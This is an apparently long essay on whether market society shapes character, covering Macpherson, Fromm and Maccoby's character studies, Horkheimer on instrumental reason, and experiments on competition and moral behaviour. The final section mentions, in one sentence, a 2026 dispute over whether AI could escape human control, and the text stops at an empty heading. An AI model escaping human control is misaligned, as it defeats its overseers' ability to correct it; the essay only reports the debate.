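In *Democratic Theory* (1973), Macpherson set out an alternative to possessive individualism. He thought the market encourages people to see themselves as consumers and appropriators with unlimited desires. He instead saw the person as "a doer, a creator, an enjoyer of his human attributes", which is close to Fromm's contrast between having and being. According to Cunningham, the capacities Macpherson had in mind include rational understanding, moral judgement, making or contemplating art, friendship and love, and sometimes religious experience. On this view, a good society would help everyone to develop these equally.

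Macpherson held that people need one another's cooperation to develop such capacities, and that one person's development does not hinder another's. This is clearly true of friendship, but less true of two violinists who want the same place in an orchestra, since both may play beautifully but only one will get the job.

He also treated the two ideals as opposites, assuming that whatever advanced the market ideal set back self-development. Leiss points out that Marx was less one-sided, arguing in the *Grundrisse* that capitalism breaks down old limits on what people need and enjoy, and so helps to create the many-sided individuals who might one day live without it. Macpherson took his ideal largely from John Stuart Mill and never explained how a market society could have produced it.

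Late in his career, Macpherson concluded that "developmental democracy", his name for a society in which everyone can develop their capacities equally, would depend largely on working people "changing their priorities from consumer satisfaction to work gratification". By his own 1962 argument, this would probably not be enough, because the eight employees already have the priorities he recommends and still work 50 hours a week. Macpherson also wanted to replace the capitalist market. If he was right about contented people, they can't act on better priorities until a new economy, or just a limit on working hours, makes it safe for them to stop at 40.

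## How could an economy shape character?

Macpherson's contented employees work 50 hours a week while still wanting to go home at five. Erich Fromm, who studied sociology before becoming a psychoanalyst, asked how people like them might come to want to stay late. He combined Marx's idea that the way people make a living shapes their lives with Freud's idea that character consists of lasting drives, many of them unconscious. This gave him a theory of how living in a market society could make people acquisitive, which is the formation claim.

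### Wanting to do what one has to do

A group's social character is the set of traits its members share because of how they live. Maccoby (1982) explains in *Social Character vs. the Productive Ideal* that its function is to lead them to behave in ways that keep their society running. Michael Maccoby trained as a psychoanalyst under Fromm, worked with him for years, and accepted much of the theory he criticized.

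In *The Sane Society* (1955), Fromm illustrated the mechanism with the habits that industry required. A factory can't run unless hundreds of people arrive on time and keep a steady pace. If each of them decided every morning whether to be punctual, too many would come late. Threats would get them there on time, but frightened people do complicated work badly, so the factory runs best if its workers feel uncomfortable when they are late.

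People learn to value punctuality as children. Parents who live by the clock scold a child who dawdles, and teachers reward the one who is ready when the bell rings. Employers later pay the punctual adult more, but by then he would be punctual anyway, because he also gets satisfaction from behaving as he thinks a person should. Fromm thought that social character makes people "want to act as they have to act" (quoted in Keir, 2022, *The House That Fromm Built*).

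Fromm's standard example was the "hoarding" character of the nineteenth-century middle class, which combined orderliness, thrift, punctuality and respect for authority. Freud had traced such traits to toilet training. Fromm thought this couldn't explain why so many people of one class shared these traits at the same time, so he looked for the cause in the economy.

A trait's usefulness to an economy doesn't explain why people have it, though, unless something produces the trait. Factory owners would also have profited from workers who needed no sleep, but no such workers exist. Fromm thought the family produced the useful traits, but Maccoby complains that Fromm never worked out a theory of how children develop. Anthropologists had found that feeding and toilet training don't determine a group's character. Maccoby suggests that a general emphasis on control, which parents bring home from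 work, may shape it instead.

An economy might shape character through children's play, which Maccoby, Modiano and Lander (1964) studied in *Games and Social Character in a Mexican Village*. They treated games as one of many influences, along with child-rearing, folklore, religion and manners, and did not conclude that games were decisive. With so many influences on a child, it is hard to say how much of any trait comes from the economy.

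Fromm also allowed for "character lag". Because character forms early and changes slowly, people may keep traits that suited an earlier economy. The idea is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because lag can account for any trait that doesn't fit the current economy. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say beforehand which traits should survive, in whom, and for how long.

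### Selling oneself

Fromm thought that a new social character was replacing the hoarder in the twentieth century. In *Man for Himself* (1947), he called it the marketing orientation. As large organisations replaced small businesses, more people made a living by persuading someone to hire them, and skill was only part of what they sold. A stockbroker, a secretary, a professor and a hotel manager must each offer a different personality, but it has to be one that is in demand. Fromm compared such people to handbags because both have to be in fashion.

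A person with the marketing orientation values himself as a buyer would. A carpenter can see whether his table stands straight, whatever anyone pays for it, but someone who sells his personality has no such check, so his self-respect rises and falls with his success. In *The Sane Society*, Fromm noticed the same attitude towards things when people call a bridge a "three-million-dollar bridge", as if the price were the most important thing about it.

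In Macpherson's possessive individualism, a worker owns his capacity to work and rents it out. Fromm's marketing character goes further and treats his whole self as merchandise. This differs from greed, because someone can badly want to be in demand without wanting much money.

Fromm supported the idea mostly with observations like these, and many of them fit a simpler explanation. A hotel receptionist who smiles at rude guests may only be doing what her job requires. If she stops smiling when she gets home, only the compulsion claim applies to her. Fromm's claim requires that she can no longer tell which of her smiles are sincere, and watching her at work can't show whether that is true.

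### Having and being

Fromm (1976), in *To Have or to Be?*, described two modes of living. In the having mode, people relate to the world by possessing and controlling it, and in the being mode, by taking an active part in it. He illustrated the difference with two poems about flowers. Tennyson plucks his, "root and all", hoping to understand it, while the Japanese poet Bashō looks closely at a flower by a hedge and leaves it there. Fromm also compared two kinds of student. One writes down every word of a lecture and may leave with full notebooks and no new thoughts. The other listens, asks herself questions, and leaves with a different view of the subject.

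Fromm's criticism of the having mode exempted what he called "existential having", which is owning the things people need to stay alive, such as food, clothes and tools. He was criticizing people who feel that they *are* what they own, and who therefore always need more and fear losing what they have.

Fromm saw the "acquisitive society", organised around private property and profit, as the basis of the having mode. But his own book contains evidence that the attitude is older. One chapter finds criticism of having in the Old and New Testaments and in Master Eckhart, a German mystic who died around 1327, which suggests that people already craved possessions. The pair of poems doesn't support his explanation either, since Bashō's Japan had plenty of prosperous merchants.

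Acquisitiveness, as used here, also includes wanting more status, which people can do without a market. On the Pacific coast of North America, chiefs competed for rank at potlatches, ceremonies at which they gave away or destroyed valuable goods. Fromm could answer that he never said markets created greed, only that a market society makes an acquisitive character normal where it used to be exceptional. That comparative claim is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence about how common the trait is under different economic arrangements.

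### A Mexican village

Fromm tested his ideas empirically twice, by Gallistl's (2014) count. The first test, a survey of German workers in the early 1930s, dealt mainly with character and political beliefs. The second, which bears more directly on the economy, was a study of a village of 800 people near Cuernavaca between 1958 and 1963. Fromm and Maccoby published it as *Social Character in a Mexican Village* (1970).

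They gave a questionnaire to 406 adults, 95 per cent of the village's adults. Foster (1971) reports that sixty people also described inkblots in Rorschach tests, and sixty-six made up stories about pictures in another test. According to Fabrega's (1970) review, the questions were open-ended, interviewers wrote down the answers word for word, and a rater then interpreted them for underlying motives. The analysis used 63 variables.

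Fromm and Maccoby sorted the villagers by how they got what they wanted. "Receptive" people waited for good things to come from others, "hoarding" people found security in saving, and "exploitative" people took things by force or cunning. Each orientation could be more or less "productive", which roughly meant active, creative and capable of love. Most people had a mixture of orientations. Counting secondary traits, 71 per cent were receptive, 55 per cent hoarding and 26 per cent exploitative.

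The types matched people's economic positions. According to Maciel and Padilla (1972), landowners tended to be productive and hoarding, landless day labourers unproductive and receptive, and the village's new entrepreneurs productive and exploitative. (Foster calls the labourers exploitative, but this is probably a slip, since he also says few villagers were both unproductive and exploitative.) Among landholders, those who were productive and hoarding did better than those who were unproductive and receptive.

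The best evidence for formation concerns villagers whose ancestors had been plantation peons. A peon depended on his master, so waiting for favours made some sense. After the revolution of 1910–20, such families received *ejido* land, which the state grants to a community for its members to farm. Maccoby says that many of their receptive descendants were psychologically ill-equipped to use it. This looks like character lag, because the passivity that suited the plantation persisted after it was gone.

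There are other explanations. These families may have started with fewer tools, less money or less schooling than their neighbours. Success or failure may also have shaped character, since a farmer whose crops fail three years in a row may stop expecting much from his own efforts. Fromm and Maccoby measured the villagers' character during a single period, so we can't tell from their correlations whether character or economic success came first.

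Even if the account of the peons is right, it shows that plantations made people passive, not that markets make people acquisitive. The study's evidence on acquisitive people points to selection. The roughly fifteen productive-exploitative villagers had been misfits in the traditional village, but they became its richest people and its leaders when new economic opportunities arrived. Fromm and Maccoby called this "social selection", meaning that the new economy promoted people who already had the right character.

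Systems other than capitalism also called for a new character. In an early version of the book's opening chapter, Fromm and Maccoby (1969) say that a successful modern peasant must be open to new ideas and willing to cooperate, plan and invest. They found a gap between these demands and peasants' character in every rapidly industrialising country, including most of the Soviet bloc.

The researchers also tried changing the villagers' conditions by organising a boys' club and involving the village in it. They concluded that new conditions could turn antagonism and selfishness into cooperation. This is encouraging, but a quick change in behaviour is hard to reconcile with a theory that character forms early and changes slowly. Maccoby himself later warned that changes in behaviour under strong incentives don't prove that character has changed.

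Readers disagreed about whether the study confirmed the theory. Bay Path University's *Fromm*, a textbook chapter, says it did. Fabrega found the concept of social character useful but was "convinced that they had not empirically demonstrated it". The book left out almost all descriptions of individual people to protect the villagers' privacy, so he couldn't compare the ratings with the lives behind them. Fabrega seems closer to the truth, since a correlation in a single village can't confirm a theory about how economies form character.

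### Two hundred and fifty managers

Maccoby then studied people much nearer the centre of American capitalism. For *The Gamesman* (1976), he and his colleagues interviewed 250 managers, executives and engineers at a dozen companies, mostly in electronics. According to Maccoby (1972), an interim report on the first 200, over a hundred had completed a long questionnaire and seventy had taken the Rorschach test. Most worked for two multinational corporations.

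The typical manager in the interim report was, in the village study's terms, a productive hoarder, and he does not sound insatiable. He was in his late thirties, married with three children, and two generations away from the farm. He earned between $15,000 and $25,000 a year and thought the ideal income lay in the same range. More than half of the managers said they would rather run a small company than rise high in a large one.

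The most successful managers were tougher and more ambitious, and enjoyed taking risks. Maccoby called this type the "gamesman", and distinguished him from the "craftsman", who cares about making a good product, the "jungle fighter", who wants power, and the "company man", who identifies with the organisation. The gamesman wants to win. His salary matters to him mainly as a score, and he doesn't want to fall behind the others.

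This is still an acquisitive disposition, because it is a desire for status. It may be harder to satisfy than greed for money, since a person can decide he has enough to live on but must keep beating his rivals to stay ahead of them. In *The Games People Play*, a review of the book, Connolly doubted that money mattered so little to people with mortgages and children who needed an orthodontist.

Maccoby himself explained managers' characters mostly by selection. He wrote in 1972 that companies drew managers mainly from traditional small-town backgrounds and then "opened" them somewhat. According to Connolly's summary of the book, people with the wrong character for the top either lost out along the way or gave up for lack of desire. In *Character and Work in America*, Maccoby and Terzi (1974) used "psychostructure" to mean the pattern of character types that an organisation requires at its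 different levels. They held that large organisations both select and develop these types.

How much selection a company does seems to depend on how much competition it faces. Maccoby observed that a regulated monopoly could employ scientists who followed their own interests, whereas a company fighting for a small share of the market had to put its best people on urgent problems. Semiconductor companies needed executives with a gambler's instinct. These executives had to guess when to stop improving a design and start producing it, because if they waited for the perfect design they could lose to a rival with a worse one.

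Maccoby also described two ways the work itself changed people. Engineers told him it had made them more confident, cooperative and open-minded. But he thought careerism left managers with an "underdeveloped heart", because an ambitious person learns to ignore any compassionate or courageous impulse that might damage his career. Only the second effect supports the case against capitalism, and it is harder to measure than the first.

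Interviewing each manager once can't distinguish formation from selection. Maccoby would have needed to interview recruits when they were hired and again ten years later, including those who had left. The results would support formation if the recruits who stayed had hardened, or selection if they were already hard when hired and the gentler ones had left.

The study also relied on managers who volunteered, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Gamesman*. In 1977, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the book never reported the answers to the study's 229-question questionnaire. The book introduced only five of the 250 people and rarely showed them at work. The reviewer also doubted that gamesmen were on their way to the top, since the typical interviewee worked only 40 to 45 hours a week and the book's hero was thinking of leaving for law school. One large company had closed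 its centre for grooming future leaders after finding that at least half of those who reached the top had never attended it.

A few years later, Maccoby argued that the gamesman was obsolete as a leader and that a contracting economy called for leaders who cared about others and inspired trust (Kirkus Reviews, *The Leader*). If the character needed at the top can change that fast, companies must be getting it mainly by promoting different people, because a few years is too little time to raise a new generation differently. So even if *The Gamesman* was right about who succeeded in the 1970s, it supports the selection claim much better than the formation claim.

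### Character types and the critic's taste

Both studies relied on analysts to work out what people really wanted. Maccoby (1974) discusses an executive who said she valued challenge and independence. He concluded from her interview that what she called challenge was "anxious struggle and lonely careerism". His reason was that most of the challenge she described was competition with other executives for the top jobs. But it is hard to see what she could have said to change his mind, since he took her talk of independence as a disguise and any talk of loneliness would have confirmed his reading.

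Behaviour can't show which character a person has either, because the same act can come from opposite characters. Maccoby and Terzi draw a reasonable distinction between two imagined men who refuse the same mechanised job, one because he is passive and self-indulgent, the other because he is an independent craftsman who resents becoming part of a machine.

Character types can still be tested. Raters who don't know a person's job or income could score the answers separately, and a researcher could check whether the raters agree and whether their scores predict what the person does next. The village study came closest to this, because a farmer's prosperity can be established without the questionnaire. But raters could easily have worked out who was prosperous from the answers about work and money.

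Maccoby's most serious criticism of Fromm, his teacher, is that Fromm's ideal of health, the "productive" person, was not grounded in clinical and historical study as his other types were. Its models were artists, Zen masters and Christian mystics. But few people have an artist's talent, Zen masters exercise unquestioned authority over their disciples, and celibate mystics don't raise children. Fromm noted that people with the modern "marketing" character could be fair and flexible, but he never tried to describe a healthy version of it. Maccoby believed this was because the character repelled him.

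A theory of how character forms could still be right despite this criticism, because it can explain why people become adaptable without judging adaptability to be shallow. But Fromm's claim that market society damages people needs a standard that doesn't depend on his own preferences. That standard could be what people say about their own lives. Maccoby and Terzi used a 1969 survey of American workers, in which the self-employed were much more satisfied than employees with their freedom to decide how to work and their chances to develop their abilities. The comparison makes self-employment look better than it is, because people whose businesses had failed would no longer be counted as self-employed. It also isn't evidence against markets, because the self-employed depend on them too.

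### Reason about ends and reason about means

Most of the managers in Maccoby's interim report believed that advanced technology contributed to "dehumanization", yet few worried about the social effects of their own products. They were intelligent people who solved difficult problems, but their jobs did not usually involve asking whether those problems should be solved.

Max Horkheimer had described this kind of thinking in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). He distinguished "objective" reason, which judges whether an end is worth pursuing, from "subjective" reason, which finds suitable means to ends that it takes for granted. Later writers usually call the second kind instrumental reason. Plato used objective reason when he asked what a good life was. A consultant who works out how to sell more cigarettes uses only subjective reason, even if her plan is brilliant.

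Horkheimer accepted that every society has to find efficient means to its ends, but he objected that people had come to think reason could do nothing else. If they were right, saying that freedom is better than oppression would only express a preference, like preferring red to blue. Someone who walks up a mountain for its own sake would look slightly foolish, unless he could say that the walk will improve his health and help him work.

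He and Adorno tied this way of thinking to market society partly through exchange. To trade different things, people have to express their value as amounts of money. *Dialectic of Enlightenment* argues that this habit spreads until whatever can't be counted seems unreal. A forest and a car park then differ mainly in what they would earn. Another link is self-preservation, because a person who must compete for a living has to keep calculating what will help him succeed, and his rivals can get ahead while he asks whether the contest is worthwhile.

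Although Horkheimer valued tolerance, he gave it part of the blame. It freed people from churches that had dictated their ends, but it also encouraged them to treat all ends as matters of taste. This suits sellers, who only need to know what customers will pay. Horkheimer and Adorno thought the result was dangerous, because reason of this kind can't supply a fundamental argument against murder, only an estimate of whether the murderer is likely to get caught.

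Instrumental reason is only loosely linked to markets, since Horkheimer and Adorno traced it back to long before capitalism. Their model of the calculating individual is Homer's Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely while his crew row on with wax in their ears. They call him a prototype of the bourgeois, but applied to a Bronze Age king, the word means little more than "calculating". Soviet planners and generals have also pursued fixed targets without asking whether the targets were worth reaching. At most, markets are one of several arrangements that encourage instrumental reason.

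Horkheimer also faces a version of the complaint against Fromm, because someone who wants reason to judge ends will presumably have views about which ends are good. He didn't think people could simply return to Plato or medieval theology, and he offered no replacement. But his criticism doesn't require one, just as an engineer who doesn't know whether a product should exist can still point out that no meeting has ever discussed the question.

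Horkheimer's argument also doesn't depend on Fromm's claim about greed. An engineer who loves her family and wants little for herself can spend thirty years making missiles more accurate without asking whom they will hit. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later applied this argument to his own profession. The argument concerns the division of labour as much as a type of person, so a company could begin to address the problem by requiring someone to explain in writing why a product should exist. Whether the company could then afford to cancel the product would depend on how much competition it faced.

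## Does competition make people behave worse?

Fromm and Maccoby couldn't tell whether the villagers' work had shaped their characters or their characters had suited them to the work. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random who competes. If the competitors then behave worse, their upbringing can't be the reason, since both groups should have a similar mix of upbringings. People have argued for three centuries about whether competition worsens behavior, and economists have now run dozens of experiments like this to test it.

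### Civilising, corrupting or feeble

*Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (Hirschman, 1982) describes some thinkers who believed that markets civilise people, some who believed that markets corrupt them, and some who thought capitalism was too weak to remake the older society around it.

In the mid-eighteenth century, the view that commerce civilises people was conventional wisdom. Montesquieu wrote that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. The most detailed explanation Hirschman could find was in Samuel Ricard's commercial handbook, first published in 1704. Ricard said a merchant depends on people trusting him, so he learns to be honest, prudent and polite. He avoids vice, "or at least his demeanor exhibits decency and seriousness", because a scandal would damage his credit.

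Ricard's "or at least" separates two different effects. A merchant who only looks decent is responding to pressure from his customers, and might cheat them if he could do it secretly. This is a benign version of the compulsion claim. If he has come to dislike cheating, commerce has changed him, which is a benign version of the formation claim. David Hume and Adam Smith also credited commerce with making people hard-working, frugal, punctual and honest. Fromm, who admired thrift and punctuality less, later listed them as hoarding traits.

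The view that commerce corrupts people had supporters on both left and right. English conservatives complained about commercial society in the 1730s, and Marx and Engels wrote a century later that capitalism dissolved love, family and patriotism. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch added that markets can't work without trust, truthfulness and restraint, which they inherited from earlier societies and are gradually using up. Hirschman includes Horkheimer among these critics, because Horkheimer thought civilised society still depended on what was left of ideals that instrumental reason had already undermined.

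Joseph Schumpeter held the feeble view during the First World War. He thought capitalism by itself would lead to peace, and that Europe was at war because capitalism had been too weak to get rid of an older, aristocratic taste for heroics. If he was right, capitalism was not to blame for the war, but it had also done very little to civilise Europe's rulers.

Hirschman thought markets probably civilise and corrupt people at the same time. Trading builds trust between people, and it also teaches them to be calculating about everything. This is sensible, but Hirschman offered no way to tell which effect is larger. In *Moral Views of Market Society*, Fourcade and Healy found scholars still defending all three views.

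### A mouse or ten euros

In the best-known experiment, from *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) showed participants a video of mice suffocating in gas, then offered some of them a choice between €10 and saving a mouse. The mice were real animals left over from research, and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved. Of the 124 people who made this choice alone, 46 per cent took the money.

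Other participants entered a market in which a "seller" and a "buyer" bargained over how to divide €20. If they agreed on any division, the mouse died. This time 72 per cent of the sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. When the goods were morally neutral, the market made little difference. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

According to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press report on the study, people ignore their own moral standards when they act in markets. People who ignore their standards still have them, so even on this reading the experiment is evidence that a market can change people's behavior, but it doesn't establish whether a market changes their character.

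Falk and Szech also tried a market with many buyers and sellers. Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) quotes them as saying that prices for life "deteriorate tremendously" there. Prices can fall without anyone's values changing. Suppose four sellers would let a mouse die for €2, €5, €8 and €15, and a fifth would refuse any price. A buyer who meets one of the five at random may have to pay €8 or €15, or may fail to make a deal. A buyer who can choose among them all will deal with the seller who wants €2. The trade then goes to the person who minds least, which is closer to the selection claim than to any erosion of values.

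Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the difference in Falk and Szech's main comparison might come from repetition instead of the market. The people who chose alone made one decision, while those in the market bargained ten times, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round.

Bartling and colleagues varied bargaining and repetition separately. Their participants, 604 students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Some students bargained with a partner over the 20 francs, and others decided alone whether to accept various divisions of the money. Half of each group did this once and half did it ten times. (Another 62 students judged what most people would think of taking the money, and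 all but one expected disapproval.) The table shows the percentage of deciding students who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8 | 74.5 | 56.6 |

The gap between 41.2 per cent among students who decided alone once and 74.5 per cent among those who bargained ten times almost exactly matches Falk and Szech's result. But students who made the same number of decisions behaved much the same with or without a market.

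Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the experimenters counted. Someone whose price varies is more likely to name a low one at least once in ten rounds than in a single round. About 40 per cent of the students who decided alone ten times never changed their price, and they were no greedier than students who decided once. Of those who did change it, nearly 90 per cent named 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42 per cent did so even in their most generous round. The median price also fell, so counting doesn't explain the whole effect. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another, though they don't claim to have shown this.

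The re-examination also has limits, because with about a hundred students making decisions in each group, it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points between market and non-market conditions. It does not claim that markets are harmless in general, only that these experiments don't show them to be harmful. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) had already gone further, arguing that the mouse experiment supports the exact opposite of the conclusion originally drawn from it.

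Two people dividing €20 are also a poor model of the competition that worried Marx. Neither has a rival who will take the deal if he refuses, and by refusing he would lose a few euros, not his livelihood. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the compulsion claim.

### Forty-five versions of the same experiment

If changing the number of rounds can remove a famous result, researchers need to know how much their conclusions depend on such details. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams from around the world to each design an experiment testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs online in January 2022 and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 per design. Half the participants in each design competed and half did not.

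The teams defined competition and moral behaviour very differently. In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, for ten pence per correct answer. The competitors also got 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, so they had an extra reason to lie. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen, with £10 for the fastest of 25 competitors, and afterwards decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, people encoded words for symbolic medals, then could spend a little of their own money to raise or lower the amount other people had.

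Huber and colleagues found that competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. This is less than half the size of the 0.2 effect that researchers usually call small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 53 per cent of competitors behaved worse than the typical non-competitor, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

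The average is more trustworthy than one taken from published studies because the organisers fixed the main analysis in advance and reported all 45 results, whereas researchers often don't publish experiments that find no effect. However, in four designs, competitors and non-competitors dropped out at different rates, and excluding those designs shrinks the estimate to −0.066. The teams also rated one another's designs, and the better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition, although the ratings didn't reliably predict the results.

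The differences between the designs matter as much as the average. Huber and colleagues found much more variation than luck could explain in samples of 400 people. They estimated that the true effects, which each design would find with unlimited participants, have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition makes people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten.

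A researcher who runs one experiment, however large and careful, learns mostly about that experiment. This applies to the mouse and leprosy experiments, which each used a single design. Allowing for chance as well as differences between designs, Huber and colleagues calculated that a single design drawn from their collection could easily produce an effect anywhere from −0.477, a substantial harm, to 0.308, a moderate benefit.

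The average also depends on what the teams chose to study. Twenty-three of the 45 designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity and nine measured generosity to other players. Another 45 teams with other interests might have produced a different average. An average effect close to zero can also occur when competition improves behaviour in some situations and worsens it in others. Huber and colleagues tried to identify those situations, but the type of behaviour and the type of competition together explained at most 6.4 per cent of the variation.

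One difference between the designs bears directly on the claims about competition. In 26 designs, behaving badly could help a person win. If someone lies about his puzzles to get the bonus, competition has given him a reason to lie, and he may be as honest as ever when there is nothing to gain. This is a mild form of what the compulsion claim describes. In the other 19 designs, the moral choice couldn't affect the contest. If someone gives less to charity because he has just been competing on a slider task, the contest has briefly changed how he treats people, which is a little closer to formation. The two kinds of design didn't produce clearly different results, but with so few of each, the comparison could only have detected a large difference.

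Neither kind of experiment tests formation as Fromm understood it, because five minutes of moving sliders can't shape a person the way a childhood does, whatever its effect on the next five minutes. The experiments also put participants under very little pressure. Someone who loses 70 pence by staying honest doesn't have to close her firm, so competition could have a small effect online and still have a large one on a manufacturer who is about to go bankrupt.

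### Bad conduct without bad character

In 2004, the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition can make firms behave much worse even if nobody becomes greedier. According to *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, he reasoned that competitive pressure gives firms strong incentives to use child labour, evade taxes or pay bribes, because these practices cut costs and help a firm survive.

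Suppose two shoe importers have the same principles, but one is short of cash. He bribes a customs officer to record half his shipment, saves half the duty and lowers his prices. The other importer despises bribery, but now loses customers every week. He can start bribing, find an honest way to save as much money, or close. If he closes, only bribe-payers remain, because one man was desperate and the other left the trade. Someone who surveys the remaining importers may wrongly conclude that the shoe trade corrupts people.

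This is the compulsion claim, with some selection if the honest importer closes. The online experiments can't refute it, because it depends on losses that threaten a firm's survival. But describing the incentive doesn't show how often firms give in to it. The same reasoning can also favour good conduct, since the honest importer might gain business if customers found out about the bribes and cared. The sociologist Georg Simmel pointed out that rivals compete for a third person, the customer, and so have to study what she wants, sometimes before she knows it herself.

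Ricard and Shleifer can therefore both be right. Competition pushes firms towards whatever wins customers, so its effect on morals depends on what customers notice and care about. Ricard's merchant is honest with people who can take their business elsewhere. The child in the factory, the taxpayer and the mouse are not his customers, so his reputation protects them only if his customers care how they are treated. The civilising argument is therefore stronger for the people who trade with a firm than for third parties affected by externalities.

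Competition can also undermine the relationships on which Ricard's argument depends. Hirschman noted that in economists' ideal of perfect competition, large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers trade without getting to know one another, so they can't build trust. This made it hard for economists who wanted to praise markets for their efficiency to also claim that they make people more sociable. People might instead learn to be decent in less perfect markets, where they bargain, complain and deal with each other repeatedly.

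### Fairness to strangers

Researchers can compare societies, since they can't assign people to grow up with or without markets. Henrich and colleagues ran three experiments in 15 populations for *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They measured each population's market integration by the percentage of its calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

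One of the experiments was the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner. They divide it that way if the partner accepts, and neither gets anything if the partner refuses. Even a selfish player might offer half, for fear that the partner will refuse. In the related Dictator Game the partner can't refuse, so a generous offer is better evidence that the player wants to be fair.

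Across two projects covering 24 societies, people in more market-integrated societies made fairer offers in economic games. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review, reports that this held whether or not the other players could punish an unfair offer, and that income, wealth, education and community size didn't account for it. The proposed explanation is that people who often deal with strangers need norms of fair dealing and gradually come to hold those norms as their own. Critical theorists also claim that markets shape people's values, but in nearly the opposite direction.

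The causation could run the other way, because markets may spread more easily where people already treat strangers fairly. Fair-minded people might also move to market towns. The same review cites research on 57 communities in Ethiopia that suggests migration doesn't explain the pattern there, because customary land rights tie people to where they live. It's still possible that fairness helped markets spread.

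People who buy their food also don't necessarily face much competition. A family that sells a few goats and buys rice takes part in a market, but may face far less pressure than a shopkeeper with a rival across the street. According to *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, another review, one of these sets of experiments included only one community from a fully market-based society, in rural America. That community was also the most generous and trusting. This counts against the idea that capitalism makes people mean to strangers, but comparing Americans with small-scale societies can't show what happens when an already capitalist economy becomes more competitive.

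*Market exposure and human morality* (Enke, 2023) increased the number of societies studied to 943 by using folklore. A folklorist had recorded which of 2,564 motifs appeared in each group's stories, and other researchers had identified the concepts in each motif. Enke counted how many of 30 market concepts, such as "trade" and "money", appeared in a group's stories, then compared this with how much the stories dealt with sharing, trust, guilt and fairness.

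Groups whose stories scored one standard deviation higher on the market index also had stories that scored 0.29 higher on prosociality (helping and sharing, minus selfishness), 0.41 on trust, 0.40 on universalism and 0.44 on moral emotions such as guilt and shame. The pattern persisted among neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart. But these relationships leave most of the variation unexplained. The correlation for universalism was 0.22 after the basic controls, so markets accounted for about 5 per cent of the remaining differences.

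Enke also found what he calls tentative evidence that markets cause part of the pattern. This evidence comes from groups near old trade routes or in places with varied ecology, where neighbours have more to exchange. He warns that counting words ignores their context, so a tale in which a merchant promises fairness and cheats everyone would still count towards both markets and fairness.

Both sides of the old dispute could also cite his measure of universalism. It compares how often stories mention general values, such as justice and tolerance, and group values, such as family, homeland and obedience. A society can score higher because it cares more about strangers or because it cares less about its own group. Montesquieu would call a higher score civilisation, while Marx and Engels could cite it as evidence that capitalism dissolves family and patriotism.

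Like Fromm's theory of social character, Enke's explanation holds that people acquire the values their economy needs. Fromm thought modern capitalism needed people who sell themselves, while Enke thinks trade needs people whom strangers can trust, and an economy could easily need both. In an article published by the IMF (2025), Enke gives kinship a similar role, since people who rely less on their relatives have more reason to be fair to everyone else.

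In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2024) hired workers for real jobs in several countries through a labour-market intermediary and randomly assigned them to be paid individually or by tournament, where pay depended on beating other workers. In poorer countries, tournament pay made workers more inclined to think that some acts are wrong whatever good they might do, especially when the acts affected outsiders. Productive workers gave more to charity and less productive ones gave less. The donations may only reflect who had money to spare, but that wouldn't explain the change in moral views. This is some evidence against the idea that competing makes people unscrupulous, though the jobs were temporary, so the study can't show the effects of competing for years.

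### Fair and still acquisitive

None of this research measures acquisitiveness, which is what the formation claim is mainly about. Willingness to offer a stranger half of a windfall is a different trait, and someone can easily have both. A grocer may give every customer the right change and still be eager to open a second shop. The desire to get rich can even be the reason someone is honest, as it is for Ricard's merchant.

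The cross-cultural results therefore count against the charge that markets make people treat strangers unfairly. They are barely evidence against Fromm's and Macpherson's complaint about endless wanting, because people can treat strangers fairly and still always want more. A villager may also be quite content with what he has and still offer an outsider nothing.

In 2007, the psychologist Tim Kasser and his colleagues argued that American corporate capitalism encourages self-interest, competition and the pursuit of financial success, and that these aims conflict with caring about other people and one's community. If they are right, a strong desire for money tends to weaken concern for others. But their argument was mainly theoretical, drawing on existing research, and a conflict between two sets of values doesn't establish that capitalism determines which one people choose. Ambitious people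 also move to places and jobs that reward ambition, so a link between capitalism and these values could partly reflect where people choose to live and work.

Henrich's method could be adapted to test this. Researchers could visit remote villages before a road connects them to a market, and again ten and twenty years later. On each visit, they could ask people to divide money with a stranger and also ask how much land, money or rank would be enough. They could then check whether the answers to the second question rise faster than in similar villages that the road hasn't reached.

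## How have critics applied the argument to AI?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the critique of instrumental reason to computing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Later critics of AI have mostly drawn on Marx and written about competition between companies. They disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and this dispute became heated in September 2026, with socialists on both sides.

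### Tasks that computers should not do

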